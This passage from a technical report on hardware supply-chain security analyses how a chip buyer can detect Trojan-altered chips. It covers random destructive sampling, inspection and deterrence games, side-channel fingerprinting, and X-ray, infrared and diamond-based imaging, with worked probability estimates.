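In this example, destroying more chips stops helping once the buyer has destroyed about half the lot. The adversary's best option is then to alter a single chip, which has a probability of m/N, or 1%, of ending up in critical equipment, however many of the others the laboratory destroys. To get below 1%, the buyer would need a larger lot or fewer critical chips.

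The 6.9% figure is a large improvement on the 95% for a chip that can do its damage anywhere, and it requires no extra inspections. The improvement comes entirely from the adversary not knowing which chips will matter.

### Cut-and-choose

Cryptographers use a similar procedure called cut-and-choose. One party makes many copies of an encrypted program, known as a garbled circuit. The other party opens some of them at random to check them, and runs the rest. *The Cut-and-Choose Game and Its Application to Cryptographic Protocols* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2016) treats this as a game in which a cheat chooses how many bad copies to make. It calculates the chance that the check finds nothing with the same hypergeometric formula used for chips. Lecture notes from the University of Maryland give the simplest case, in which the receiver checks all but one of the *l* copies and catches a cheat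 with probability 1 − 1/*l*. The cheat's remaining chance of 1/*l* is the same as m/N for a buyer with one critical chip.

Cryptographers get far better odds than a chip buyer can. They commonly aim for a failure probability of 2<sup>−40</sup>, or about one in a trillion. One reason is that checking a copy can take far fewer computing resources than running one. When running a copy takes 100 times the resources of checking it, the best plan that Zhu and colleagues found is to make 514 copies, check about 500 of them and usually run 13. For a chip buyer, checking a chip costs more than running it, because each check requires weeks of laboratory work.

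The other reason is that many of these protocols give a correct result even if some of the copies they run are bad. In the type described by Huang, Katz and Evans, the receiver takes the majority answer. To succeed, a cheater must get every bad copy past the check, and the bad copies must make up at least half of those the receiver runs.

Zhu and colleagues also recommend choosing the number of checks at random and keeping it secret until the copies exist. A cheat who knows how many copies the receiver will run can make just enough bad ones to spoil the majority. This advice doesn't carry over to a buyer with a few critical chips. If the buyer tosses a coin to decide whether to destroy 25 chips or 75, instead of always destroying 50, the adversary's best chance rises from 6.9% to about 7.7%, because destroying 25 fewer chips raises that chance by more than destroying 25 extra lowers it.

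Keeping a fixed sample size secret wouldn't help much either. An adversary who misjudged the size and altered ten chips instead of 18 would still succeed 6.0% of the time, and one who altered 30 would succeed 5.8%.

### What could undo the protection

The 6.9% figure holds only if the adversary cannot influence where the chips go. If it can steer an altered chip to critical equipment after the sampling, it needs to alter only one, and its chance returns to 95%. The chips therefore need guarding, and the draw has to be unpredictable.

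A buyer can also accidentally make the assignment less random. Suppose critical equipment uses only the 100 fastest chips in the lot, and the adversary can predict which ones these will be. A random sample of 50 from the whole lot would contain only about five of the fast chips. The adversary could alter about ten of the fast ones and succeed roughly 40% of the time. To prevent this, the buyer should take the sample from the same group of chips that will supply the critical equipment.

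The same problem arises if the buyer reuses an assignment that the adversary knows, for example by always sending the first ten serial numbers to the same unit. Spare parts also count toward m. If critical equipment needs ten chips at first and 40 replacements from the same lot over the years, m is 50 rather than 10, and the adversary's best chance is about 26%.

The calculation also assumes a perfect inspection. If the laboratory accidentally misses half of the altered chips it examines, destroying 50 chips is about as useful as destroying 25, and the adversary's best chance rises to about 12%. Systematic misses are worse, because an adversary who knows of an alteration that the method can't reveal will put it in every chip and be certain of success. Even if the adversary only guesses that an alteration has a 20% chance of being invisible, altering every chip gives it a 20% chance of success,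 which is better than its chance if it alters 18.

In 1963, American officials planning inspections for a nuclear test ban saw how several uncertain steps can combine to give a small chance of success. Inspectors would have to detect a suspicious event, select it from many others, search the right area and find evidence there. In *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*, Smith multiplied the probabilities of these four steps and found that five inspections a year would have about a 1 in 100 chance of uncovering a violation. Under more generous assumptions, six inspections would have a 3 in 100 chance. Chip inspection depends on a similar series of steps, from drawing the sample to the analyst's verdict.

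### Equipment that fails only if several chips are altered

Engineers can design critical equipment so that one bad chip can't make it give a wrong answer. They can fit two chips and stop the equipment if their outputs differ, or fit three and follow the majority. The table applies these designs to ten critical units supplied from the lot of 1,000, with 50 chips destroyed and the rest assigned at random. The adversary chooses the best number of chips to alter for each goal.

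| Chips in each unit | Chance of a wrong answer in at least one unit | Chance that at least one unit contains an altered chip |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Two, compared | 0.2% | 13% |
| Three, majority vote | 0.6% | 18% |

Voting makes a wrong answer about 11 times less likely, because two altered chips have to end up in the same unit. The adversary would have to alter about 37 chips to have a reasonable chance of that, and the laboratory would then discover the attack 86% of the time.

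But the extra chips also give the adversary more targets. If one altered chip can leak an encryption key by itself, the last column applies, and the three-chip design is the worst. An adversary who only wants to stop the equipment needs to alter just one chip in the two-chip design. The circuit that compares the outputs must also be trustworthy.

The figures assume that the adversary can't hide the Trojan from the laboratory. If it can, it will put the same Trojan in every chip, and all three chips may give the same wrong answer at once. For this case, *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography*, by Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues, proposes a simple trusted circuit that sends the same input to some of its untrusted chips, chosen at random, and compares the answers. If testers have tried up to T inputs beforehand, the circuit will almost certainly detect Trojans that give wrong answers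 on much more than 1/T of the inputs. The paper proves this for a design with 12 copies of the chip and conjectures that two would be enough.

The guarantee covers only chips that keep no memory of earlier inputs and whose inputs arrive independently of one another. It also allows a small share of wrong answers, since the same rare input could trigger the Trojan in every copy. That may be acceptable for a circuit that does the same job billions of times, but not for one that must work at one critical moment.

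### Repeated purchases

The adversary has a 6.9% chance of succeeding with one lot. If the buyer orders ten such lots, and the adversary attacks each one regardless of earlier discoveries, it has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once.

If the first discovery ends the campaign, perhaps because the buyer changes supplier, the adversary should be more patient and alter one chip in each lot. That chip has a 5% chance of going to the laboratory and a 1% chance of going into critical equipment. Over enough lots, the adversary succeeds before it is discovered with a probability of

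m / (m + t) = 10 / 60 ≈ 17%

This plan would take about 17 lots on average to either succeed or be discovered, so it is realistic only against a regular customer.

A buyer who can't inspect every lot has another problem, which Dresher and Maschler's early games help to explain. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, describes the model as a contest over several stages between a customs inspector and a smuggler. Suppose that a buyer will receive two lots and can inspect only one, and that before preparing the second lot, the adversary learns whether the buyer inspected the first. In this example, an inspection always finds any sabotage, and the adversary gets 1 point for success, −1 for discovery and 0 for doing nothing.

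If the buyer inspects the first lot with probability p, sabotaging that lot earns the adversary 1 − 2p points on average. Waiting earns an average of p points, because the adversary will sabotage the second lot only if the buyer has already used the inspection. The buyer does best by setting p to one third, which makes the two options equal. The buyer should save the inspection two thirds of the time, because an unused inspection still discourages an attack on the second lot.

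Splitting inspection effort between lots may be better than choosing one lot. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* analyzes how to divide inspections between two parties. The inspector should spread the effort over both parties if each additional unit of effort raises the chance of detection by less than the one before, and concentrate on one party chosen at random if each additional unit raises it by more.

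A buyer with two lots of chips normally learns more by sampling from both, because the tenth chip from a lot adds less information than the first. But a laboratory may have to ruin several chips of a new design before it can inspect one properly. If the two lots contain different designs and the buyer can spare only a few chips, taking them all from one lot may be better.

### What discovery costs the adversary

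Avenhaus (2004) writes in *Applications of Inspection Games* that an inspector wants first to deter violations, and then to detect any that happen anyway. Cryptographers also model deterrence, using a model that Aumann and Lindell proposed in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* for adversaries who will cheat if they can get away with it. Nargis and Hasan, in *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model*, define the "deterrence factor" as the minimum probability that the honest parties catch a cheat. If a buyer destroys 50 of 1,000 chips, the deterrence factor is only 5%, because the adversary may alter just one chip.

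Whether 5% is enough depends on what the adversary stands to gain and lose. Suppose that success is worth G and discovery costs L, and that the adversary cares only about the average result. An attack is worthwhile if the chance of success times G is greater than the chance of discovery times L. When the altered chip has to reach critical equipment, altering one chip gives the best ratio of success to discovery, namely m to t. So the buyer deters every possible attack if

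L > (m / t) × G

With ten critical chips and 50 destroyed, deterring the adversary requires a loss from discovery greater than a fifth of the gain from success. With only ten destroyed, the loss has to exceed the full gain. If an altered chip can do its damage anywhere, the adversary succeeds 95% of the time and is discovered 5% of the time, so the loss would have to be 19 times the gain.

An inspection can't deter adversaries who don't know about it, but the Defense Science Board wanted to hide American detection methods from them. The buyer could announce how many chips it destroys and keep secret which alterations its laboratory can detect.

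The adversary's loss if discovered, L, is hard to estimate. Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection may not deter a violator who doesn't expect the consequences to outweigh the gains. He considered four consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political response of the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go beyond that. Any of these could follow the discovery of a Trojan, and the factory could also lose customers.

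However, the factory can blame a courier or a packaging firm. It can also dismiss the report as fake, a problem the Flashbots workshop could not solve. The University of Maryland notes describe cryptographic protocols in which an honest party that detects cheating obtains a certificate that proves the cheating to others, and nobody can forge one to frame an innocent party. A chip buyer has no such certificate, so an adversary may expect to deny the tampering and lose little more than that lot of chips.

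Deterrence is weakest against a state that expects to use its Trojan only once. *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* notes that an adversary may leave a design alone if the risk and consequences of exposure outweigh the benefits. A state that plans to disable an enemy's radars on the first day of a war may value the benefits very highly. It would also expect the war to end trade and normal relations, so discovery after the fighting starts would do it little further harm.

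A discovery during a routine inspection would come years before the attack, while the state still had customers and diplomatic relations to lose. It would also prompt the buyer to examine other chips from the same source. Even a state planning a single attack therefore has some reason to hesitate, though less if it can work through a front company or alter the chips in a foreign warehouse.

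## Using the destroyed sample to check every remaining chip

Destroying more chips is an expensive way to lower an adversary's chances. A buyer can learn more from the same sample by measuring the chips before the laboratory takes them apart. If the laboratory finds the chips clean, the measurements show how a clean chip behaves, and the buyer can measure every remaining chip and compare the results.

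Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues proposed this in 2007, in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar, in *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection*, describe the procedure:

1. The tester feeds random inputs to some chips and records how much power they draw.
2. The laboratory takes a few of these chips apart to confirm that they contain no Trojan.
3. The recordings from the clean chips become the reference, or fingerprint.
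4. The tester feeds the same inputs to every other chip and sets aside any whose power use does not match.

A chip's power use, heat, timing and radio emissions are side channels, physical by-products of its work. Measuring them leaves the chip usable. The tester also doesn't have to guess what triggers a Trojan, because its extra circuitry can draw a little current or slow a signal even while the Trojan is inactive.

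### Telling a Trojan from normal variation

No two clean chips draw exactly the same power. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar divide each power reading into the power the design needs, measurement noise, the effect of small differences in manufacturing (process variation), and whatever a Trojan adds. The tester can remove most of the noise by averaging many measurements of the same chip. Averaging doesn't reduce process variation, because it is built into the chip.

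Suppose that clean chips draw 100 milliwatts on average, with a standard deviation of 2 milliwatts, and that the readings follow a bell curve. If the buyer flags every chip more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average, or above about 104.7 milliwatts, 1% of clean chips will be flagged by mistake. The share of altered chips flagged depends on d, the power the Trojan adds divided by the standard deviation:

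sensitivity = Φ(d − 2.33)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations.

| Power the Trojan adds | d | Altered chips flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mW | 0.05 | 1.1% |
| 2 mW | 1 | 9% |
| 4 mW | 2 | 37% |
| 4.7 mW | 2.33 | 50% |
| 8 mW | 4 | 95% |

A Trojan that adds 0.1% to the chip's power is almost undetectable with this test. It would have to add nearly 5% to be flagged half the time.

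Agrawal and colleagues therefore treated each recording as many measurements rather than relying on total power, and looked for combinations of those measurements that hardly vary between clean chips. If the standard deviation of one such combination were 0.05 milliwatts instead of 2 milliwatts, and the Trojan still added 0.1 milliwatts to it, d would be 2 and the test would flag 37% of altered chips.

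### The early results

The 2007 experiments simulated encryption circuits. *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of University of New Mexico course slides, lists Trojans that took up between 0.01% and 10% of the circuit, and process variation of up to ±2%, ±5% or ±7.5%. According to the slides, the method could detect Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the chip.

That result depended on favorable conditions. Jin and Makris say in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* that the method works when the Trojan is relatively large and process variation is low, but may miss small Trojans when variation reaches 7.5%. The simulations also left out measurement noise.

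Even a Trojan that takes up 0.01% of a modern chip is large. A trigger of 400 transistors on a chip with a billion transistors takes up 0.00004%, or 1/250 as much. Du, Narasimhan and colleagues also warn that existing side-channel methods become less sensitive as designs grow.

Jin and Makris measured timing instead of power. A Trojan that barely changes a chip's total power may noticeably delay the one path it interferes with. They simulated an encryption circuit and recorded the delay at each of its 64 outputs for 163 input patterns, or 10,432 delays per chip. For each output, software reduced the delays to three numbers and drew a boundary around the values from clean chips. A chip was suspect if it fell outside at least one of the 64 boundaries.

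They detected every chip with a Trojan that altered a signal directly, even though these Trojans took up only 0.13% of the circuit. A fourth Trojan, a counter that only read a signal, took up 0.76% but was harder to detect because it added less delay.

The boundaries came from 990 simulated clean chips. In the paper's procedure, the laboratory takes the reference chips apart to confirm that they are clean, so a buyer who used 990 reference chips from a lot of 1,000 would have ten chips left.

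### Tests on real chips

The UNM slides describe a 2010 experiment by Aarestad and colleagues on 45 real 65 nm chips. Each chip had a grid of small test circuits that could imitate a Trojan by drawing extra current at a chosen spot. The team measured the current at four points on each chip because a local change is easier to see in one region's current than in the total. They compared these currents in pairs and flagged a chip if any of the six pairs was more than three standard deviations from the normal pattern.

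The team took one clean set of readings per chip and 90 with an imitation Trojan that drew 8 to 62 microamps. Correcting for differences in each chip's wiring raised the number of Trojans detected. The correction needed extra circuits that the designer had to include before manufacture, so a buyer of existing chips couldn't use it.

Even with a limit of three standard deviations, a clean chip can fail any of the six comparisons by chance. If the measurements follow a bell curve, each comparison wrongly flags 0.27% of clean chips, so the six together could flag up to 1.6%, or about 16 chips in a lot of 1,000.

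Lecomte, Fournier and Maurine (2017), in *An On-Chip Technique to Detect Hardware Trojans and Assist Counterfeit Identification*, compared a Trojan's effect with normal variation. They put 60 ring oscillators on FPGAs. A ring oscillator is a loop of gates that switches back and forth at a speed set partly by the local voltage, and each of these took about 6,667 picoseconds per cycle. Adding a 64-bit circuit as a stand-in for a Trojan lengthened the cycle by about 150 picoseconds at the nearest oscillator and 20 elsewhere. Switching the circuit on added only 5 to 9 picoseconds more, so a dormant Trojan can be nearly as visible as an active one.

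But two clean boards differed by more than 500 picoseconds, over three times the Trojan's largest effect, and oscillators on the same board differed by more than 200. Lecomte and colleagues therefore judged whole production lots, assuming that nobody would realistically alter only one chip. Averaging over many chips cancels random variation and leaves any change they share, but if every chip is altered, the buyer could learn as much by taking one apart. Averaging is little help when only some chips are altered, because one altered chip in 1,000 moves the average by a thousandth of the Trojan's effect.

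Backscattering, in which the tester aims a radio signal at the chip and records what comes back, has given better results for single chips. After training on one chip, researchers tested nine others and detected dormant Trojans in every measurement where one was present, with no false alarms. But nine clean chips without a false alarm show, with 95% confidence, only that the false-alarm rate is below about 28%, which could still mean 280 false alarms in a lot of 1,000.

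Other recent work tries to do without trusted chips for comparison. Tahghigh and Salmani (2026), in *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, analyzed radio emissions from encryption designs with four Trojans and clearly separated the clean state from the state with a Trojan active. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger may never see the active state. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) argues for testing finished chips from the outside, but acknowledges that aging and process variation blur the results and that controlling false alarms may require larger samples.

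None of these experiments supports a general figure such as "50% sensitivity" for a modern processor. Most used FPGAs or small encryption circuits, with Trojans the researchers had chosen themselves.

### What the second stage gains

Even a mediocre test of every chip can be worth far more than a few extra random draws. Suppose that one chip in a lot of 1,000 is altered. Destroying five at random gives a 0.5% chance of drawing it. If the buyer then tests the other 995 with a sensitivity of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 1% per chip, the chance that the altered chip is among the five or gets flagged is

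0.005 + 0.995 × 0.5 ≈ 50%

The test will also flag about ten clean chips. The buyer can't tell which flagged chip is altered, if any, so the laboratory destroys all the flagged chips next, bringing the total destroyed to about 15. Fifteen chips drawn at random would have a 1.5% chance of including the altered one, and a 50% chance would take 500. At the earlier estimate of €10,000 to photograph a chip's bottom layer, microscope time costs about €150,000 for 15 chips and €5 million for 500.

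Because an altered chip is 50 times as likely to be flagged as a clean one (50% against 1%), a flag raises the odds that a chip is altered from 1:999 to about 1:20.

The next table varies the test's sensitivity and keeps the false-alarm rate at 1%. It assumes that destructive inspection never misses an alteration and that the test's misses are independent. Independence is plausible where process variation causes the misses.

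| Sensitivity of the test | Chance of detection, 1 altered chip | Chance of detection, 10 altered chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (useless) | 1.5% | 14% |
| 10% | 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | over 99.9% |

A useless test flags chips at random, so destroying the flagged ones is no worse than ordinary sampling. Even a test with 10% sensitivity makes catching a single altered chip seven times as likely. If the destructive inspection has a sensitivity of 80%, the 50% in the third row falls to 40%.

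A buyer who can't afford ten more inspections could keep the flagged chips, 1% of the lot, out of critical equipment. If the check has a sensitivity of 50%, this halves the risk from a single altered chip. But the buyer wouldn't find out whether someone had sabotaged the lot.

An adversary who knows the test can cause it to flag altered chips less often than clean ones. Someone who alters finished chips one at a time could measure them first and choose those that draw unusually little power, so that the Trojan brings them up to the average. The buyer should therefore still pick some chips at random, because the adversary can't influence that choice in this way.

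### If the reference chips are altered

If every chip in the lot contains the Trojan, so do the reference chips, and comparing fingerprints won't expose it because all the others will match. The buyer then depends entirely on the laboratory noticing the Trojan when it takes the reference chips apart. If the laboratory can't see the alteration, such as a swap between two lookalike cells, it will accept the altered chips as a clean reference.

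If only some chips are altered, the danger is that an altered reference chip passes inspection. Suppose one of five reference chips is altered, and the Trojan raises its reading by four standard deviations. This raises the reference average by 0.8 standard deviations and roughly doubles the apparent spread. A limit set 2.33 apparent standard deviations above the new average would flag only about 6% of the other altered chips, compared with 95% if all five reference chips were unaltered.

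Five chips are too few to measure the spread well, even if all are clean. The 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. If the true value were twice the estimate, the test would flag about 12% of clean chips instead of 1%.

Measuring the whole lot before destroying any chips is more reliable. The readings from 1,000 chips give a good estimate of the spread, and may fall into separate groups if the adversary altered many chips. The laboratory can then take apart a few chips chosen at random, those with the most unusual readings, and at least one from each group. Comparing chips from the same wafer removes some of the process variation. But the laboratory has to inspect a chip from every wafer, because the chips on a fully altered wafer would all match.

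Some methods compare a chip with itself, including one that Du and colleagues call self-referencing. A related method compares a chip's current at different times during its operation, and can work even if every chip contains the Trojan. These methods work only if the Trojan disturbs something the tester measures.

### X-rays that can resolve transistors

An image of each chip would be better evidence than a measurement of its power use. X-ray ptychography comes closest to the detail of an electron microscope. A narrow, highly uniform X-ray beam steps across the sample in overlapping spots, and a detector records the pattern that scatters from each one. Software then calculates what structure would produce all the patterns. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

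*An Ultra-Compact X-Ray Free-Electron Laser* (2020) cites a resolution of 14.6 nanometres from 2017 work at the Swiss Light Source. In 2024 a team there reached 4 nanometres on a commercial chip from the 7 nm generation, according to Physics Today (2024). The main cause of blur was a slight wobble in the beam. The team replaced each long exposure with a burst of short ones so that its software could measure and correct the wobble.

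The image took 40 hours and covered a tiny volume. At the reported rate of 14,000 resolution elements a second, that is enough time to scan a cube about 5 micrometres on a side. At that rate, scanning just the bottom micrometre of a die 5 mm on a side would take about 880 years. Physics Today reports that a synchrotron upgrade could in theory cut the 40 hours to one, which would reduce the 880 years to 22.

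For images this sharp, researchers cut a tiny piece out of the chip, which destroys it. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, say that X-rays can also image fully intact dies, but that high-resolution X-ray methods are too slow for large-scale inspection. They plan to speed them up by exploiting the regular, layered structure of chips.

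IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, tried to speed up whole-chip imaging through its RAVEN program (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics). The goal was to image every layer of a 10 nm chip, over an area of one square centimetre, in less than 25 days. That speed would help greatly in studying one chip, but at 25 days each, a single machine would need 68 years to image 1,000 chips.

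Access is another obstacle, because the method needs a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator. *BeST* (2026) used one in Hamburg to image part of a commercial 40 nm microcontroller. The researchers had exposed the die and thinned it from the back. After that treatment, a buyer would have to protect and retest a chip before using it.

Laboratory X-ray machines are easier to get but show less detail. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) puts the resolution of commercial machines at 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, too coarse for the transistors and finest wires of a modern chip. It describes a faster detector for a laboratory instrument that had needed about 240 hours to image the same region of a chip. *Design of a 3000-pixel transition-edge sensor x-ray spectrometer for microcircuit tomography* (Szypryt, 2022) describes a tabletop instrument that uses an electron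 beam to make X-rays in a thin layer placed over the chip. A new detector was expected to make this instrument up to 60 times faster.

### Whether the X-rays harm the chip

X-rays can trap charge in a transistor's insulation, which makes the transistor leak current or switch at the wrong voltage. Physicists measure the dose in grays, or joules absorbed per kilogram. The best evidence about this damage comes from chips they built to work inside X-ray detectors.

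| Dose | Effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million grays | The radiation-hardened half of a chip still worked, with more leakage | *X-ray analog pixel array detector* |
| 10 million grays | Test chips still worked, with 30% to 40% more noise | *AGIPD design* |
| 100 million grays | The test chip stopped working, then recovered partly after heating | *AGIPD design* |

The first row comes from *X-ray analog pixel array detector for single synchrotron bunch time-resolved imaging* (2010) and the others from *Challenges for the Adaptive Gain Integrating Pixel Detector (AGIPD) design* (2013). An ordinary processor, not designed for radiation, may fail much sooner. The speed of exposure, which *Dose rate dependence of TID damage to 65 nm CMOS transistors* (2024) investigates, also matters, so a slow laboratory test may not predict the effect of an intense scanning beam.

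Sharper images need far more radiation. By a common rule of thumb, the dose rises with the fourth power of the resolution, so going from 14.6 to 4 nanometres takes about 180 times as much. Thick silicon makes this worse by blocking most of the X-rays, which is a good reason to thin a chip before scanning it. Going by the 2010 detector figures, half a millimetre of silicon lets through only about one in 1,300 X-rays at 8 kiloelectronvolts, compared with one in nine at 12.

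Aidukas and colleagues list reducing radiation damage among the aims of their new scanning methods. None of these experiments scanned a modern processor at transistor resolution and then switched it on. Until someone does, a buyer should assume that such a scan damages the chip. This assumption doesn't apply to the ordinary X-rays that NASA's Langley center requires for every part, because they only have to show the package, the bond wires and the outline of the die.

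### Infrared light through the back of the chip

Andrew Huang's method is called "Infra-Red, in situ", or IRIS. It is unrelated to DARPA's IRIS program, which also produced an infrared microscope. Silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres, and an ordinary camera sensor without its infrared filter can still detect some of this light. Huang shines a 1,070-nanometre lamp at the back of a chip and photographs the light that reflects from the lowest metal layer. He can do this with a chip that is already soldered into a finished product.

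The equipment is cheap. Huang's 2024 slides price a hand-operated version at under €300 and an automated one at about €5,000. The automated version takes less than ten seconds per picture, and joining about 200 pictures takes 10 to 15 minutes, with some manual cleanup, so each chip takes about 50 minutes. One machine could photograph 1,000 chips in a little over a month of continuous running, and ten machines, costing about €50,000, could do it in a few days.

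The pictures show no detail smaller than about a micrometre. A typical logic cell at 28 nm is 0.8 micrometres tall, so cells appear as fuzzy blobs. Huang expects the method to reveal an added block of circuitry easily. He rates an addition of 10 to 100 cells as "probably detectable", because fitting them in would usually disturb the layout around them. However, a careful adversary could keep the overall pattern the same. Huang was still trying to train software to count the gates in each area, so there is no detection rate yet.

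An edit confined to the middle layers of metal would not change the picture. Huang says a change of doping would not either. The method also requires a package that exposes the back of the silicon, which rules out plastic packages. The wafer must be lightly doped, and Intel's wafers scatter too much of the light.

Huang suggests combining the infrared pictures with a self-test built into the chip. A Trojan could defeat the self-test by faking the right answers, but a good self-test would make the faking circuit large enough to see in infrared. By his rough calculation, a few extra bits of stored data would make it visible at 28 nm. The designer has to plan for this before manufacture, and nobody has yet demonstrated the combination against a real Trojan.

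Infrared pictures can serve as another fingerprint. The buyer photographs the sample chips before the laboratory takes them apart, then compares those pictures with pictures of the rest of the lot.

### Magnetic images from a diamond

Currents in a chip create magnetic fields, and a diamond with defects near its surface can be used to image them. The defects glow red, and the glow changes with the magnetic field. Ashok and colleagues placed such a diamond on an FPGA, lit the diamond with a green laser while varying a microwave signal, and recorded the glow with a camera. Each image covered about 4 mm by 4 mm, in pixels 6 micrometres wide, and took one to five minutes.

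The method measures many places at once, so a Trojan that adds little to the total current may still show up locally. Software sorted the images into groups without being told which came from altered circuits. It detected Trojans whose triggers took up as little as 0.5% of the logic.

On a design with a million gates, 0.5% is 5,000 gates, far more than a simple trigger needs. The team had also opened the package to bring the diamond close to the die. Based on earlier work, it expected only slightly worse results with intact packages, and it planned to test custom chips later. On the published evidence, the method is promising for finding large Trojans but unproven against small ones.

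### Can anyone inspect every chip?

No available method can examine every chip in a modern lot in as much detail as destructive inspection provides. The table lists the estimated time one machine would take to examine 1,000 chips, each with a die 5 mm on a side.

| Method | Finest detail | Time for 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Ptychography, bottom micrometre only, after the hoped-for 40-fold speed-up | 4 nm | 22,000 years |
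| Infrared | about 1 micrometre | 33 days |
| Diamond imaging, four images per chip | about 6 micrometres | 3 to 14 days, plus opening the packages |

The two methods fast enough to image every chip in a lot have resolution hundreds of times coarser than that of the best X-ray images. Even after the planned upgrade, X-ray ptychography would have to become more than 200,000 times faster to match the 33 days that infrared imaging takes, and someone would have to show that the chips survive the X-rays.

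For now, the best use of the faster tests is to choose which chips to destroy. They should work well at detecting an extra die in the package, a substituted chip or a large added circuit, which are also the changes an adversary can most easily make to a few chips after manufacture. They are weakest against an adversary who prints one wafer with a slightly edited mask. Swapping a buffer for an inverter adds no gates and barely changes the power. Dorschel and colleagues assume that such a swap would be very difficult to detect through side channels, though they did not test this. If the tests flag these chips no more often than clean ones, using them to choose the sample is no more likely to catch an altered chip than choosing at random.
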